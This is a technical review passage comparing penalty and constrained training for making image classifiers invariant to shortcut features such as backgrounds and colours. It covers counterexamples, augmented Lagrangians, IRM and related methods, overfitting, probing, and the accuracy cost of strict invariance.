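This result covers linear classifiers on frozen features, such as those in GRIT, if they use logistic loss and a consistency penalty. Both terms are convex in the weights, and setting all weights to zero makes the penalty zero, which is strictly below any positive limit, so a multiplier must exist. For these classifiers, the dispute is about how to find the coefficient, unless the constraint requires exact invariance. Deep networks have no such guarantee because their loss is not convex in the weights.

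### A problem that no coefficient solves

Ramirez and colleagues adapt a one-variable counterexample. With the constraint level at 0.5, it is

$$\min_{0\le x\le \pi/2}\cos x\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sin x\le 0.5.$$

The cosine falls throughout the interval, so the answer is the largest allowed value, $x=\pi/6$, where the cosine is about 0.866.

The penalised objective is $\cos x+c\sin x$. It equals 1 at $x=0$ and $c$ at $x=\pi/2$. Between these endpoints, its graph lies above the straight line joining them, so the minimum is at an endpoint. If $c<1$, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where the sine is 1, twice the limit. If $c=1$, both endpoints are minima. If $c>1$, the minimum is at 0, which satisfies the constraint but has the highest loss on the interval.

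Using the multiplier at $\pi/6$, about 0.577, as the penalty coefficient doesn't help. The slopes cancel at $\pi/6$, but the penalised objective there is 1.155, its maximum on the interval.

The penalty fails because of the shape of the trade-off curve. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the lowest task loss available when the violation is at most $\epsilon$. Minimising the penalised loss $V(\epsilon)+c\,\epsilon$ is like raising a straight line of slope $-c$ from below until it touches the curve. If the curve sags between its ends, the line can touch it anywhere, depending on the slope. In the example, $V(\epsilon)=\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}$ is a quarter circle that bulges upwards, so the line always meets one of the ends first. A constraint limits the violation to a chosen $\epsilon$ directly, so it can also reach the points on the bulge.

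A deep network need not have such a bulge, since a loss that is non-convex in the weights can still produce a convex trade-off curve. Ramirez and colleagues point out that checking the curve's shape near a given level would require solving the constrained problem first. The counterexample also rules out only intermediate levels, because any coefficient above 1 gives $\sin x=0$. Similarly, a large enough coefficient can remove a shortcut completely, as long as the penalty's slope does not vanish as the violation approaches zero.

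### Squared penalties and the augmented Lagrangian

The slope of a squared penalty is zero where the constraint is met, so no finite coefficient on a consistency penalty brings a feature's weight to exactly zero. For example, with the loss $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ and the constraint $w=0$, a penalty of $\mu w^2$ gives $w=1/(1+2\mu)$, which is 0.048 for $\mu=10$ and 0.005 for $\mu=100$.

Large penalty coefficients can make training unstable or slow. The curvature of the objective is $1+2\mu$, and gradient descent diverges if its step size exceeds $2/(1+2\mu)$. At $\mu=10{,}000$ the step must stay below about 0.0001, so the task is learned very slowly. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, give unstable training and slow convergence as the reasons to avoid this approach.

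The augmented Lagrangian method keeps $\mu$ moderate and adds a term that is linear in the signed violation $v$:

$$L(w)+\mu\,v(w)^2+\lambda\,v(w),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\lambda+2\mu\,v(w).$$

The linear term has the same slope however small the violation is, so it can balance the slope of the task loss when the violation is exactly zero. In the example, where $v(w)=w$, setting $\mu=10$ and starting $\lambda$ at zero gives $w=0.048$, 0.0023 and 0.0001 in successive rounds, while $\lambda$ approaches 1. Each round divides the violation by 21 with $\mu$ fixed.

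The squared term also fixes the cosine problem. Ramirez and colleagues found that with plain updates to the multiplier, $x$ oscillated or stopped at an end of the interval, because the objective still has a peak at the solution. When they damped the updates, which is equivalent to using the augmented Lagrangian, $x$ converged to the right answer at every level they tried.

A fixed coefficient can also bring the solution close to the stated level if the penalty applies only to the excess over that level. Minimising $\cos x+\mu\max(0,\sin x-0.5)^2$ gives a sine of about 0.531 for $\mu=10$ and 0.503 for $\mu=100$. This is one of the classical penalty methods that Ramirez and colleagues exempt from their criticism. The counterexample is therefore evidence against omitting the level from the formula, and fixing the coefficient is less of a problem once the level is included.

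### The same constraint, enforced in two ways

Huh and Baidya compared squared penalties with the augmented Lagrangian on two measures of invariance. One was the condition behind IRMv1, which requires that rescaling the classifier's outputs cannot lower the loss in any environment. The other was their own "reciprocal twin", MRI-v1, which requires the average of output times label to be equal across environments, with labels coded as −1 and 1.

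The experiments used the original ColoredMNIST and a version with less label noise. In the less noisy version, the digit predicts the label 90% of the time, and colour predicts it 100% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. Colour agrees with the label on 10% of test images in both datasets. The oracle in the table is ERM trained on images whose colour is unrelated to the label. The results are for one choice of training settings.

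| Method | Original: test accuracy (%) | Original: test loss | Less noise: test accuracy (%) | Less noise: test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10 ± 0 | 1.44 | 80 ± 2 | 0.73 |
| IRMv1, squared penalty | 23 ± 16 | 0.69 | 52 ± 5 | 0.69 |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 66 ± 3 | 0.69 | 91 ± 0 | 0.47 |
| MRI-v1, squared penalty | 63 ± 2 | 0.66 | 86 ± 1 | 0.40 |
| MRI-v1, augmented Lagrangian | 65 ± 1 | 0.64 | 90 ± 0 | 0.29 |
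| Oracle | 74 ± 0 | 0.58 | 94 ± 0 | 0.24 |

For IRMv1, the enforcement method greatly affected accuracy. A classifier that outputs zero for every image satisfies the IRMv1 condition, and its loss is $\ln 2\approx0.69$. The squared penalty often led networks to this useless solution, even when Huh and Baidya applied it only late in training. The augmented Lagrangian usually avoided this solution.

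On the original data, the augmented Lagrangian looks less successful when judged by loss than by accuracy. It raised IRMv1's accuracy from 23% to 66% but left the average test loss at 0.69. Huh and Baidya explain this with a simplified version in which a linear classifier sees only two values, one for the digit and one for the colour. Any classifier that gives the digit more weight than the colour makes the same predictions there, so how much it still relies on colour affects its loss but not its accuracy.

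Changing the measure of invariance helped more consistently than changing how it was enforced. MRI-v1 with a squared penalty had a lower test loss than IRMv1 with the augmented Lagrangian on both datasets. In a linear example with one stable feature and one shortcut, the IRMv1 condition has four isolated solutions, and a classifier that uses the shortcut has a lower training loss than the invariant one. The MRI-v1 condition is a linear equation that holds exactly when the shortcut's weight is zero, so the problem is convex and even a plain penalty finds the invariant classifier. However, MRI-v1 requires every environment to have the same mix of labels and the same distribution of stable features.

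### Hitting a target of 70%

Ramirez and colleagues also tested how hard it is to find a coefficient. They trained a linear classifier on 400 points in two dimensions, half from each class, and required the average predicted probability of class 0 to be at least 70%. Without that requirement, the classifier was right on 99.75% of the training points and the average was 50%, so meeting the requirement had to reduce accuracy.

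They tried the same 20 values, from zero to 100, as penalty coefficients and as step sizes for an adaptive multiplier. No coefficient brought the average within a percentage point of the 70% target. The average was 54% at $c=1$ and 75% at the next value, 2.15, where accuracy had fallen to 74%. At coefficients of 10 and above, the classifier assigned every point to class 0. The adaptive multiplier reached the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes, at 84.25% accuracy. The five smallest step sizes, including zero, changed the multiplier too slowly or not at all.

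However, the multiplier settled at about 1.83 in nearly all the successful runs, and the grid search tried no coefficients between 1 and 2.15. With the multiplier at 1.83, the classifier gets the same update as under a fixed penalty of 1.83, so the penalised gradient is also zero at the constrained solution. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might well have found this solution. The test therefore supports their claim about tuning, but it doesn't show whether the constrained method found any classifier that a fixed penalty could not.

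Their second experiment, which like the first did not involve a shortcut, had a similar result for a neural network. The aim was to keep at most 50% of the network's weights active, to within one percentage point. A bisection search over penalty coefficients succeeded on its seventh training run, at $c=0.221$, which left 50.5% active. The two nearest coefficients, 0.178 and 0.274, left 54.2% and 46.9%. Interpolating between them suggests that only a narrow range of coefficients, from about 0.215 to 0.24, would have been acceptable.

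### When the constraint itself is wrong

Better tuning and better enforcement are both based on the assumption that satisfying the constraint removes the shortcut. Two theoretical results describe cases where it does not, for different reasons.

#### A relaxation that loses the constraint

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) compares the exact IRM constraint, which allows any function as the final layer, with the relaxed condition behind IRMv1, which allows only linear functions. The paper reduces ColoredMNIST to two inputs, a digit bit and a colour bit, each coded as −1 or 1. In its example, the digit bit agrees with the label 90% of the time. The colour bit agrees 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% at test.

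The table gives each classifier's output for a digit of the positive class. Outputs for the other class have the opposite signs. The loss is half the squared error.

| Classifier | Output, colour agrees with digit | Output, colour disagrees | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Relaxed IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The relaxed version relies on colour even more than ERM does. When colour agrees with the digit, the average label is 0.95 in the first environment and 0.93 in the second, so its output of 0.96 is too high in both. When they disagree, the average label is 0.38 in the first and 0.50 in the second, so its output of 0.29 is too low in both. Multiplying every output by the same number would improve one group and worsen the other. These two effects cancel exactly, and the relaxed condition depends only on their sum, so it is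 satisfied.

Increasing the IRMv1 coefficient moves the solution smoothly from the first row of the table to the last, so a larger penalty makes the classifier rely more on colour. An augmented Lagrangian would enforce the relaxed condition more precisely and reach the same bad classifier. Adding training environments does not help either if colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in all of them.

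All three classifiers in this example predict the class that the digit indicates, so the damage is limited to their confidence. The damage was also smaller in practice. When Kamath and colleagues trained small networks on images with these proportions, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. On the original ColoredMNIST, IRMv1 clearly beat ERM.

Kamath and colleagues also give a reason to prefer the penalty. With a finite number of images, the measured correlations differ slightly from the true ones, so probably no useful classifier satisfies the constraint exactly. To imitate this, they changed the proportions in three environments by at most half a percentage point, and the only classifier that still satisfied the relaxed constraint was one that output zero for every image. A penalty with a fixed coefficient tolerates small violations, so it may keep a useful classifier. A constraint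 with a level above zero could do so too, if someone knew how large the sampling error was.

#### An exact constraint that still admits shortcuts

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show that the exact constraint can fail as well. In their example the stable feature $x_1$ is 0 or 1 and determines the label completely. The shortcut $x_2$ is also 0 or 1 and agrees with the label more than half the time, at a rate that varies between environments. Consider a classifier that predicts class 1 when

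$$w_1\left(x_1-\tfrac12\right)+w_2\left(x_2-\tfrac12\right)\ge0.$$

Whenever $w_1>|w_2|$, the classifier makes no errors in any training environment. No final layer can improve on this, so the classifier satisfies the IRM constraint even if $w_2$ is far from zero. The same would be true with infinitely many environments.

Reversing the link between $x_2$ and the label would cause no errors here, because $x_1$ still outweighs $x_2$. The classifier fails when the shortcut takes values outside the training range. With $w_1=1$ and $w_2=0.5$, an image with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-2$ gets a score of −0.75 and the wrong label. In photographs, the equivalent would be a background much greener than any in training.

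This case may be more typical of photographs than ColoredMNIST is. Ahuja and colleagues argue that in most datasets labelled by people, the object alone determines the label. ColoredMNIST is unusual because its labels are noisy and colour carries information about them that the digit does not. They cite earlier tests in which IRM greatly outperformed ERM on the original ColoredMNIST but did no better on a version where the label depended only on the digit. To address this, they add a constraint on how much information the representation keeps, which favours classifiers that drop unnecessary features.

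Invariant pairs would also remove the ambiguity if the classifier had to give both images in a pair the same score, not just the same predicted class. If two images share $x_1$ but differ in $x_2$, their scores differ by $w_2$ times the difference in $x_2$, so the scores can be equal only if $w_2$ is zero.

Neither result is a reason to prefer constraints to penalties. The relaxed condition leads to the same failure whether a multiplier or a large penalty coefficient enforces it. In Ahuja and colleagues' example, the exact condition does not include the information that would identify the shortcut.

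### Is there a workable range of coefficients?

A penalty that measures the right thing also needs a coefficient large enough to suppress the shortcut and small enough to preserve the stable features. In *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang, He and Cui (2026) calculate when a range of such coefficients exists, with Landau theory, which physicists use to describe how a magnet gains or loses its magnetisation as the temperature changes.

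Their basic model gives each feature two weights, $w$ in the representation and $\theta$ in the final layer, so that its effect on the prediction is $\beta=w\theta$. Let $a$ be how strongly the feature predicts the label, $\gamma$ how much it varies between environments, $m$ the curvature of the task loss and $\mu$ the weight-decay coefficient. One penalty, with coefficient $\lambda_2$, acts on $w^2$ and the other, with coefficient $\lambda_4$, acts on $(w\theta)^2$. After training,

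$$|\beta|=\frac{\max\left\{0,\ |a|-\sqrt{\mu(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma)}\right\}}{m+\lambda_4\gamma}.$$

The first penalty removes the feature once $\lambda_2$ reaches $(a^2/\mu-\mu)/\gamma$, while the second only shrinks it. With $a=0.5$, $m=2.25$, $\gamma=1$ and $\mu=0.2$, the feature starts at 0.133. It disappears at $\lambda_2=1.05$ under the first penalty but is still 0.003 at $\lambda_4=100$ under the second.

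This is because the terms grow at different rates near zero. A feature reduces the task loss in proportion to $w\theta$, a product of two small numbers. A penalty on $w^2$ is of the same order, so it can outweigh that benefit. A penalty on $(w\theta)^2$ is a product of four small numbers, which is too small near zero to stop the feature from growing. Squared penalties on a classifier's output therefore need an ever larger coefficient, while a penalty on its internal representation can avoid this.

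Each feature has its own threshold for the first kind of penalty, and any coefficient above the shortcut's threshold and below the stable feature's removes the shortcut and keeps the stable feature. In one of Wang and colleagues' synthetic tests, the stable feature had the same true average in every environment, so a penalty on differences in average features should ideally have ignored it. Its sample averages still differed slightly. The stable feature's measured $\gamma$ was 0.029 with 256 examples per environment and 0.0005 with 8,192, compared with about 5 for the shortcut. Applying the formula to each feature separately gives a workable range of coefficients from roughly 0.6 to 56 with the smaller sample and 0.6 to 3,000 with the larger one. More data widens the range because the stable feature's sample averages differ less, so the penalty affects it less.

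Wang and colleagues then tested the idea on MNIST digits with a quarter of the labels flipped and a bright marker in one corner as the shortcut. In one setting, all four training environments contained the same digit images and differed only in the markers. In the other, each environment had different images, matched across environments for digit and approximate appearance. The table shows some of the results they got as they raised each penalty's coefficient. V-REx penalises differences in loss between environments, and Fishr penalises differences in how much the gradients vary from image to image. Reliance is the effect of switching the marker on or off, relative to ERM. Digit AUROC measures how well the classifier ranks images by the true digit class when its score is averaged over both marker states. With this label noise, perfect digit recognition would give a shifted AUROC of 0.75.

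| Images across environments | Method | Coefficient | Reliance on marker | Digit AUROC | AUROC with marker link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | ERM | – | 1 | 0.977 | 0.215 |
| Same | Mean matching | 10⁶ | 0.010 | 0.981 | 0.734 |
| Same | V-REx | 3 × 10⁴ | 0.006 | 0.974 | 0.735 |
| Same | Fishr | 3 × 10⁷ | 0.008 | 0.978 | 0.735 |
| Different | ERM | – | 1 | 0.977 | 0.217 |
| Different | V-REx | 10³ | 0.088 | 0.961 | 0.545 |
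| Different | Fishr | 10⁶ | 0.150 | 0.967 | 0.552 |
| Different | Fishr | 10⁷ | 0.013 | 0.914 | 0.543 |

When every environment contained the same images, several penalties removed the classifier's reliance on the marker and kept the digit features over a broad range of coefficients. This setting is similar to having invariant pairs, because a digit can appear with the marker in one environment and without it in another. When the environments contained different images, the penalties damaged digit recognition before they fully removed reliance on the marker. Raising Fishr's coefficient tenfold cut that reliance from 15% to 1%, but AUROC under the shift did not improve because the classifier had also lost digit features.

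The second setting also had only a quarter as many training images per environment, so the drop may be partly due to the smaller sample. Even in the easy setting, the usable coefficients for V-REx and Fishr differ by a factor of 1,000, so tuning one penalty is little help in choosing the coefficient for another.

Wang and colleagues did not test a constraint. A constraint on the same measures would probably have the same difficulty in the second setting. The measures respond to differences between the digit images as well as to the marker, and setting a level for them would not separate the two effects.

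### The remaining disagreement

Constrained training can oscillate, as Ramirez and colleagues concede, and noisy estimates of the violation from small batches can also keep the multiplier from settling. Damping, as in the cosine example, adds settings to tune. Ramirez and colleagues answer that these are reasons to improve constrained methods, and that a fixed penalty has the same noise and non-convexity and also requires a search for its coefficient. Their answer is persuasive when the chosen level of violation is a real requirement. An engineer who tunes for accuracy alone may be content with a penalty that cannot reach some levels.

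A direct test would train one deep network on a dataset such as Waterbirds-INV, using the same invariant pairs and the same measure of disagreement throughout. The experimenters would first run constrained training at perhaps ten constraint levels and record the violation, the task loss and the final multiplier for each. They would then train with fixed penalties over a fine grid of coefficients that included those ten multipliers, with several random starts for each. If a fixed coefficient equal to the final multiplier gave the same violation and task loss, the constraint's advantage would be easier tuning. If the penalised runs consistently skipped a range of violations that the constrained runs reached reliably, the trade-off curve would have a bulge there, and the penalty would be missing solutions. Worst-group accuracy on the shifted test set would show whether any of the missed classifiers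 were useful.

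## Does invariance learned in training hold on new images?

A constraint and a penalty could reach exactly the same violation and both still fail in use, because training measures the violation on the training images. People who rely on a classifier need it to ignore the nuisance attribute on images that nobody has taken yet. Let $\hat g(\theta)$ be the average violation on the training images, $g_P(\theta)$ the expected violation on fresh images from the same source, and $g_Q(\theta)$ the expected violation on images from a shifted source. A claim that the classifier is invariant to within $\epsilon$ can then mean any of these:

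$$\hat g(\theta)\le\epsilon,\qquad g_P(\theta)\le\epsilon,\qquad g_Q(\theta)\le\epsilon.$$

Training directly controls only the violation on the training images. For example, a diagnostic classifier might have a violation of 0.02 on its training scans, 0.06 on next month's scans from the same hospitals and 0.30 on scans from a hospital with a new scanner.

Methods that train towards invariance do not guarantee that it will hold on new images. Built-in symmetry holds on every image, as does GRIT's projection for the directions it found from its pairs.

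### How a perfect fit hides a shortcut

Large networks can often classify every training image correctly, which researchers call interpolating the data. Many measures of invariance then become uninformative. A network that makes no training errors has an error rate of zero for waterbirds on both water and land, however much it relies on the background. If its loss is close to zero in every environment, so are the differences in loss that V-REx penalises and the gradients that IRMv1 penalises. The network may have learned to classify by background and memorised the training images that break this rule. If so, it will misclassify more waterbirds on land than on water when tested on new images, because it hasn't memorised the new exceptions.

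Invariant pairs are harder to satisfy in this way, but a flexible model can still do it. Bai and colleagues used 512 features and 240 Waterbirds pairs. A linear classifier on those features could give both images in every pair the same score and still have at least 272 independent directions in which its scores could depend on the background.

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that interpolation can make invariance impossible to learn. In their model, the features of an image with label $y=\pm1$ are

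$$x=y\,\mu_c+\theta\,y\,\mu_s+\text{noise}.$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the stable direction and $\mu_s$ is the shortcut direction, at right angles to it. $\theta$, between −1 and 1, sets the strength and sign of the shortcut's link to the label. $\theta$ differs between the two training environments, and the learning algorithm receives each image along with its environment. There are far more features than images. Wald and colleagues score a linear classifier by its robust error, its highest error over all values of $\theta$.

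Their theorem covers any two sample sizes above 65, with $\theta_1=1$ in one environment and $\theta_2$ not too far below zero in the other. For these they construct a version of the problem, by choosing the noise, the number of features and the strengths of the two signals, in which all of the following hold with high probability:

- Simply averaging the training images, each multiplied by its label, gives a classifier that fits them all.
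- A two-stage method that does not have to fit them all achieves a robust error as low as desired.
- Any classifier that fits them all by a stated margin, however small, has a robust error of at least 50%, whichever algorithm produced it.

In this problem, there is an invariant classifier that fits every training image, but the data contain too little information for any algorithm to pick it out from the many others that fit equally well.

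The reason is easiest to see by writing the classifier as a weighted sum of training images, $w=\sum_i\beta_i y_i x_i$. With so many features, anything outside that sum has a negligible effect on how the classifier responds to the two signals. Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the total weights on images from the two environments. Leaving out noise terms, the response to the shortcut relative to the response to the stable feature is

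$$\frac{\lVert\mu_s\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2}\cdot\frac{\theta_1B_1+\theta_2B_2}{B_1+B_2}.$$

If $\theta_1=1$ and $\theta_2=0$, this ratio is zero only when $B_1=0$. But the noise in different images is almost perpendicular, so a training image is classified correctly mainly because of its own weight. Fitting every image in the first environment therefore makes $B_1$ positive, and the classifier learns both the shortcut and the noise. If $B_1=B_2$ and $\lVert\mu_s\rVert^2$ is twice $\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2$, the ratio is 1. When the shortcut reverses, with $\theta=-1$, the two responses cancel and the classifier performs at chance.

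The theorem proves that bad cases exist for linear classifiers, not that every interpolating network relies on a shortcut. When the margin is very small, these cases require a shortcut signal stronger than the stable one. Wald and colleagues expect similar results for nonlinear classifiers but leave the proof to future work. In their simulations, with 800 images in one environment and 100 in the other, IRMv1, V-REx, the MMD penalty and GroupDRO all beat ERM when there were few features. As the number of features grew, all four reached perfect training accuracy, and their robust accuracy fell to about the same level as ERM's.

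### Enforcing invariance on held-out images

The two-stage method of Wald and colleagues splits each environment's images in half. It uses one half to fit a separate classifier for each environment, $w_1$ and $w_2$, which may interpolate their training data. It uses the other half to choose only two numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and returns $v_1w_1+v_2w_2$. These numbers must make the combined classifier give the positive-class images in that second half the same average score in both environments.

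Suppose $\theta_1=1$ and $\theta_2=0.5$. Apart from noise, the fitted classifiers are $w_1=\mu_c+\mu_s$ and $w_2=\mu_c+0.5\mu_s$. The constraint gives $v_1=-0.5$ and $v_2=1$, so the shortcut term $\mu_s$ cancels and the combination is $0.5\mu_c$. The held-out half matters because $w_1$ and $w_2$ have not memorised it, so their scores there reflect the features they use. Choosing only $v_1$ and $v_2$ also leaves almost no room to overfit the constraint.

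On Waterbirds, Wald and colleagues measured the gap between backgrounds in the share of positive-class birds that the classifier missed. A penalty on this gap worked for an ordinary linear classifier until it had about 1,000 features and began to interpolate, then had no effect. In the two-stage method, the penalty reduced the gap by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features. Both stages used the whole training set, so this result gives only limited support for holding out data. The benefit may come mainly from having only two numbers to fit. The second stage also used a fixed penalty instead of a constraint, so the experiment does not show which of those works better.

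Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, bring held-out data into constrained training itself. They treat the multiplier like a hyperparameter, which engineers normally choose on validation data. In a simplified form, the updates are

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\hat g_{\text{val}}(\theta)-\epsilon)\},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\nabla\big[L_{\text{train}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\hat g_{\text{train}}(\theta)\big].$$

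If the classifier meets the required level on the training images but not on the validation images, the multiplier keeps rising. The validation set influences the network only through the multipliers, one per constraint. Cotter and colleagues' bound on the violation for new images therefore depends on the size of the validation set and the number of constraints, but not on the size of the network. With a single dataset, the corresponding bound gets worse as the network becomes more flexible.

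The proof applies to a classifier that picks at random among versions saved during training, and it assumes either a procedure that nearly solves each weighted problem or strongly convex losses. It also requires training averages to be reasonably close to the true averages for every classifier the network can represent, which may not hold for large networks. If a network has memorised its training images, $\hat g_{\text{train}}$ and its gradient may be almost zero, so a larger multiplier may have little effect. Cotter and colleagues report that simplified versions of the method improved constraint satisfaction on new data in their experiments, even where the theory did not apply. The guarantee covers new data only from the same source, so it does not extend to images from a new hospital.

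Ramirez and colleagues, in defending constraints, noted that penalties can also fail on new data. They count Cotter and colleagues' method among the few that address this problem directly. Wald and colleagues' theorem supports the point about penalties, since it applies to every method that ends up fitting all the training images, whether its weight on invariance is fixed or adaptive. Overfitting is therefore a poor reason to choose a penalty over a constraint, though it does make any level of invariance checked only on the training set unreliable.

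### Locating a failure

When accuracy drops in a new environment, the cause may be the features or the last layer. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) separate these two causes by refitting the last layer with labelled images from the new environment. The errors in this table are made up to show how the method works.

| Last layer | Where the error is measured | Error (%) | What a large increase at this step means |
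|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | training environments | 2 | the network has not learned the task |
| Refitted to the new environment | new environment | 7 | the features do not separate the classes there |
| Refitted to all environments together | new environment | 15 | the features separate the classes, but differently in each environment |
| As trained | new environment | 40 | training chose a last layer that does not carry over |

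Here 25 of the 40 points come from the last layer, so retraining it on better data is worth trying. If the error had already reached 35% in the second row, no last layer could have helped much, and the engineer would need different features. The refitting uses labels from the new environment, so this is a way to diagnose a failure after it happens.

Galstyan and colleagues measure invariance in a similar way, by training a classifier to identify the environment from the features. They do this for the training environments alone, then with new environments included, and finally within each class. If the features of each class have the same distribution in every environment and the image classifier makes no training errors, it will also make none in the new environments. Invariance across the training environments alone does not guarantee this.

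In their 2021 experiments on a version of ColoredMNIST in which each environment had its own colours, nearly every method, including ERM, produced features that did not distinguish the training environments. The features still distinguished new environments, where the error was usually above 80%. Only a penalty on statistical dependence between features and environment, with a coefficient near 1, made the features invariant in the new environments as well, and the test error fell to 9%, the same as in training. A larger coefficient destroyed useful features. With this penalty, larger networks fitted the training set better but were less invariant across training and new environments, which is consistent with Wald and colleagues' theory.

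On Camelyon17, the collection of tissue slides from several hospitals, features by contrast became more alike across hospitals during training but worse at separating tumour from healthy tissue at hospitals absent from training. Galstyan and colleagues then froze the features of a pretrained network and trained only the last layer. The hospital could be clearly identified from these features, yet ERM's test error fell from 28.7% to 7.7%. The frozen network had a different architecture and had already learned from a large image collection, so much of the gain could come from pretraining. Still, the result shows that a classifier can do well at a new hospital with features that are far from invariant.

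### Revealing the nuisance and using it

Features can contain information about the background that the classifier does not use. If one feature measures the beak and another measures water, a last layer that gives them weights of 1 and 0 does not use the water, even though the background can still be predicted from the features. SITAR relies on this distinction when it reduces sensitivity to a feature without deleting it. Removing the information completely is a stronger condition, because the classifier then cannot use it. Accuracy after a shift depends on whether the classifier uses the nuisance, not on whether the features contain it.

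Engineers often test whether the nuisance has been removed by training a small probing classifier, or probe, to predict it from the features. The probe's accuracy is hard to interpret when the label and nuisance correlate. If the background agrees with the label on 90% of images, a probe that uses only the bird's shape can still predict the background with 90% accuracy. Low accuracy can also mean the probe was too simple to find the information.

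Using a probe to remove the nuisance can do harm, as Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) show for text classifiers in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They study null-space projection, which repeatedly trains a linear probe and removes the direction it uses from the features. The method assumes that the probe uses only nuisance features. Kumar and colleagues prove that it may also use task features, even when the nuisance features alone would give it perfect accuracy. This is because standard training favours a wide margin around the decision boundary, and task features widen that margin when they happen to help separate the hardest examples.

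Suppose $m$ measures the task feature and $p$ the nuisance, and a clean classifier predicts from the sign of $m$. The probe should use the direction (0, 1) but learns (0.6, 0.8). Projecting that direction out replaces $m$ with

$$m-0.6\,(0.6m+0.8p)=0.64m-0.48p.$$

An example with $m=1$ and $p=2$ now has a value of −0.32, so its predicted class changes. The classifier, which had ignored the nuisance, now depends on it. GRIT's pair differences avoid this error if the members of each pair differ only in the nuisance.

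Kumar and colleagues confirmed the effect by applying removal methods to classifiers they had trained to be clean. In synthetic text, where sentence length was the nuisance, repeated projection eventually reduced every classifier to guessing. Stopping early did not solve this. When label and nuisance agreed on 80% of examples, changing the length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points at the point where accuracy first dropped. Adversarial training, which also relies on a probe, made a clean classifier depend on the nuisance too. The theory applies to any fixed features, including those of images, but the experiments cover only text. Kumar and colleagues recommend testing any removal method on a clean classifier, and suggest training on counterfactual pairs as an alternative.

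*Inference Dynamics* examines how image classifiers use a cue in an image, such as the background. It runs a network on the image and on a copy without the cue. It then replaces the internal values at the cue's location with those from the copy, one layer at a time. If the class score is 5 with the cue and 2 without it, a replacement that lowers the score to 2.3 has removed 90% of the cue's effect. If the score stays at 4.8, the replacement has removed only 7%, because the cue's influence has already spread to other parts of the network.

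On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, replacing internal values at one location to remove the cue typically stopped working between 57% and 66% of the way through the network. This is a weakness for corrections and heatmaps that concentrate on the cue's location in late layers, since the background can still affect the prediction from other locations. The result does not show that classifiers trained for invariance keep using the cue, because the test replaced internal values at only one location.

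The same experiments suggest that a classifier can have good worst-group accuracy and still rely on the nuisance. On Waterbirds, GroupDRO reached 91.0% worst-group accuracy with a cue residual of 0.64. The residual measures how far predictions are from those made without the cue, relative to that distance before correction, so 0 would mean that the cue no longer had any influence. A correction aimed at a layer where replacement still worked reached 93.8% worst-group accuracy with a residual of 0.14. An uncorrected classifier should score 1 by this definition, but ERM scored 0.89, so the residuals are better for comparing methods than for judging any one of them.

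### What a convincing check would measure

A direct check would use invariant pairs held out from both training and the choice of settings. The two images in each pair would show the same object with a different nuisance, and the check would measure how much the scores move and how often the predicted class changes. Results should be reported separately for each combination of label and nuisance, because an average can hide large changes in a rare group. Some pairs should come from the training source and others from new environments, with backgrounds or scanners outside the training range. Accuracy must also be reported, because a model that gives every image the same output would pass the invariance test.

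If a classifier predicts the same class for both images in each of 150 independent pairs, the true rate of changed predictions could still be as high as about 2%, at 95% confidence. Establishing the same limit for each of four groups would take 150 pairs per group. The limit applies only to the kinds of change made in the pairs, and it assumes that the editing software left the object intact.

Without pairs, Kumar and colleagues' spuriousness score offers an indirect check. Let $A$ be the classifier's accuracy on images where the nuisance contradicts its usual label, and $A^*$ the accuracy of a clean classifier on the same images. The score is

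$$\psi=\left|1-\frac{A}{A^*}\right|.$$

With $A=60\%$ and $A^*=90\%$, it is 0.33. Kumar and colleagues train the clean classifier on examples that all have the same value of the nuisance. On Waterbirds, a training set restricted to land backgrounds would contain only 56 waterbirds, so the clean classifier might be inaccurate and make the classifier being tested look better than it is.

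## What strict invariance costs when the nuisance and the label are entangled

A classifier that meets its invariance requirement on new images can still be a poor one, because the requirement may exclude accurate classifiers along with those that use the shortcut. Take 1,000 training images, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds, with a background that agrees with the label 90% of the time:

| | On water | On land |
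|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 450 | 50 |
| Landbirds | 50 | 450 |

Suppose the requirement is overall independence, so the classifier must predict "waterbird" equally often on both backgrounds. A flawless classifier has a gap of 0.8 between its rates on the two backgrounds. Changing one prediction closes the gap by at most 1/500, so closing it completely takes at least 400 changes. Every change to a flawless set of predictions is an error, which leaves at most 600 correct predictions, or 60%. If the agreement rate is $a$ and the constraint level allows a gap of $\epsilon$, the same count gives

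$$\text{highest accuracy}=1-\frac{(2a-1)-\epsilon}{2}\qquad\text{for } \epsilon\le 2a-1.$$

A level of 0.02 therefore raises the cap only to 61%.

A classifier can reach 60% accuracy by mislabelling 200 of the waterbirds on water and 200 of the landbirds on land. Its accuracy is then 56% on the two common groups and 100% on the two rare ones, so it responds to the background in the opposite direction from the shortcut. A classifier that uses only the bird cannot reach 60% under exact overall independence. If it predicts "waterbird" for a share $q_1$ of waterbirds and $q_0$ of landbirds, whatever the background, it predicts "waterbird" at rates of $0.9q_1+0.1q_0$ on water and $0.1q_1+0.9q_0$ on land. These rates are equal only if $q_1=q_0$, which gives 50% accuracy. On these data, a classifier that satisfies exact overall independence must therefore either guess or use the background.

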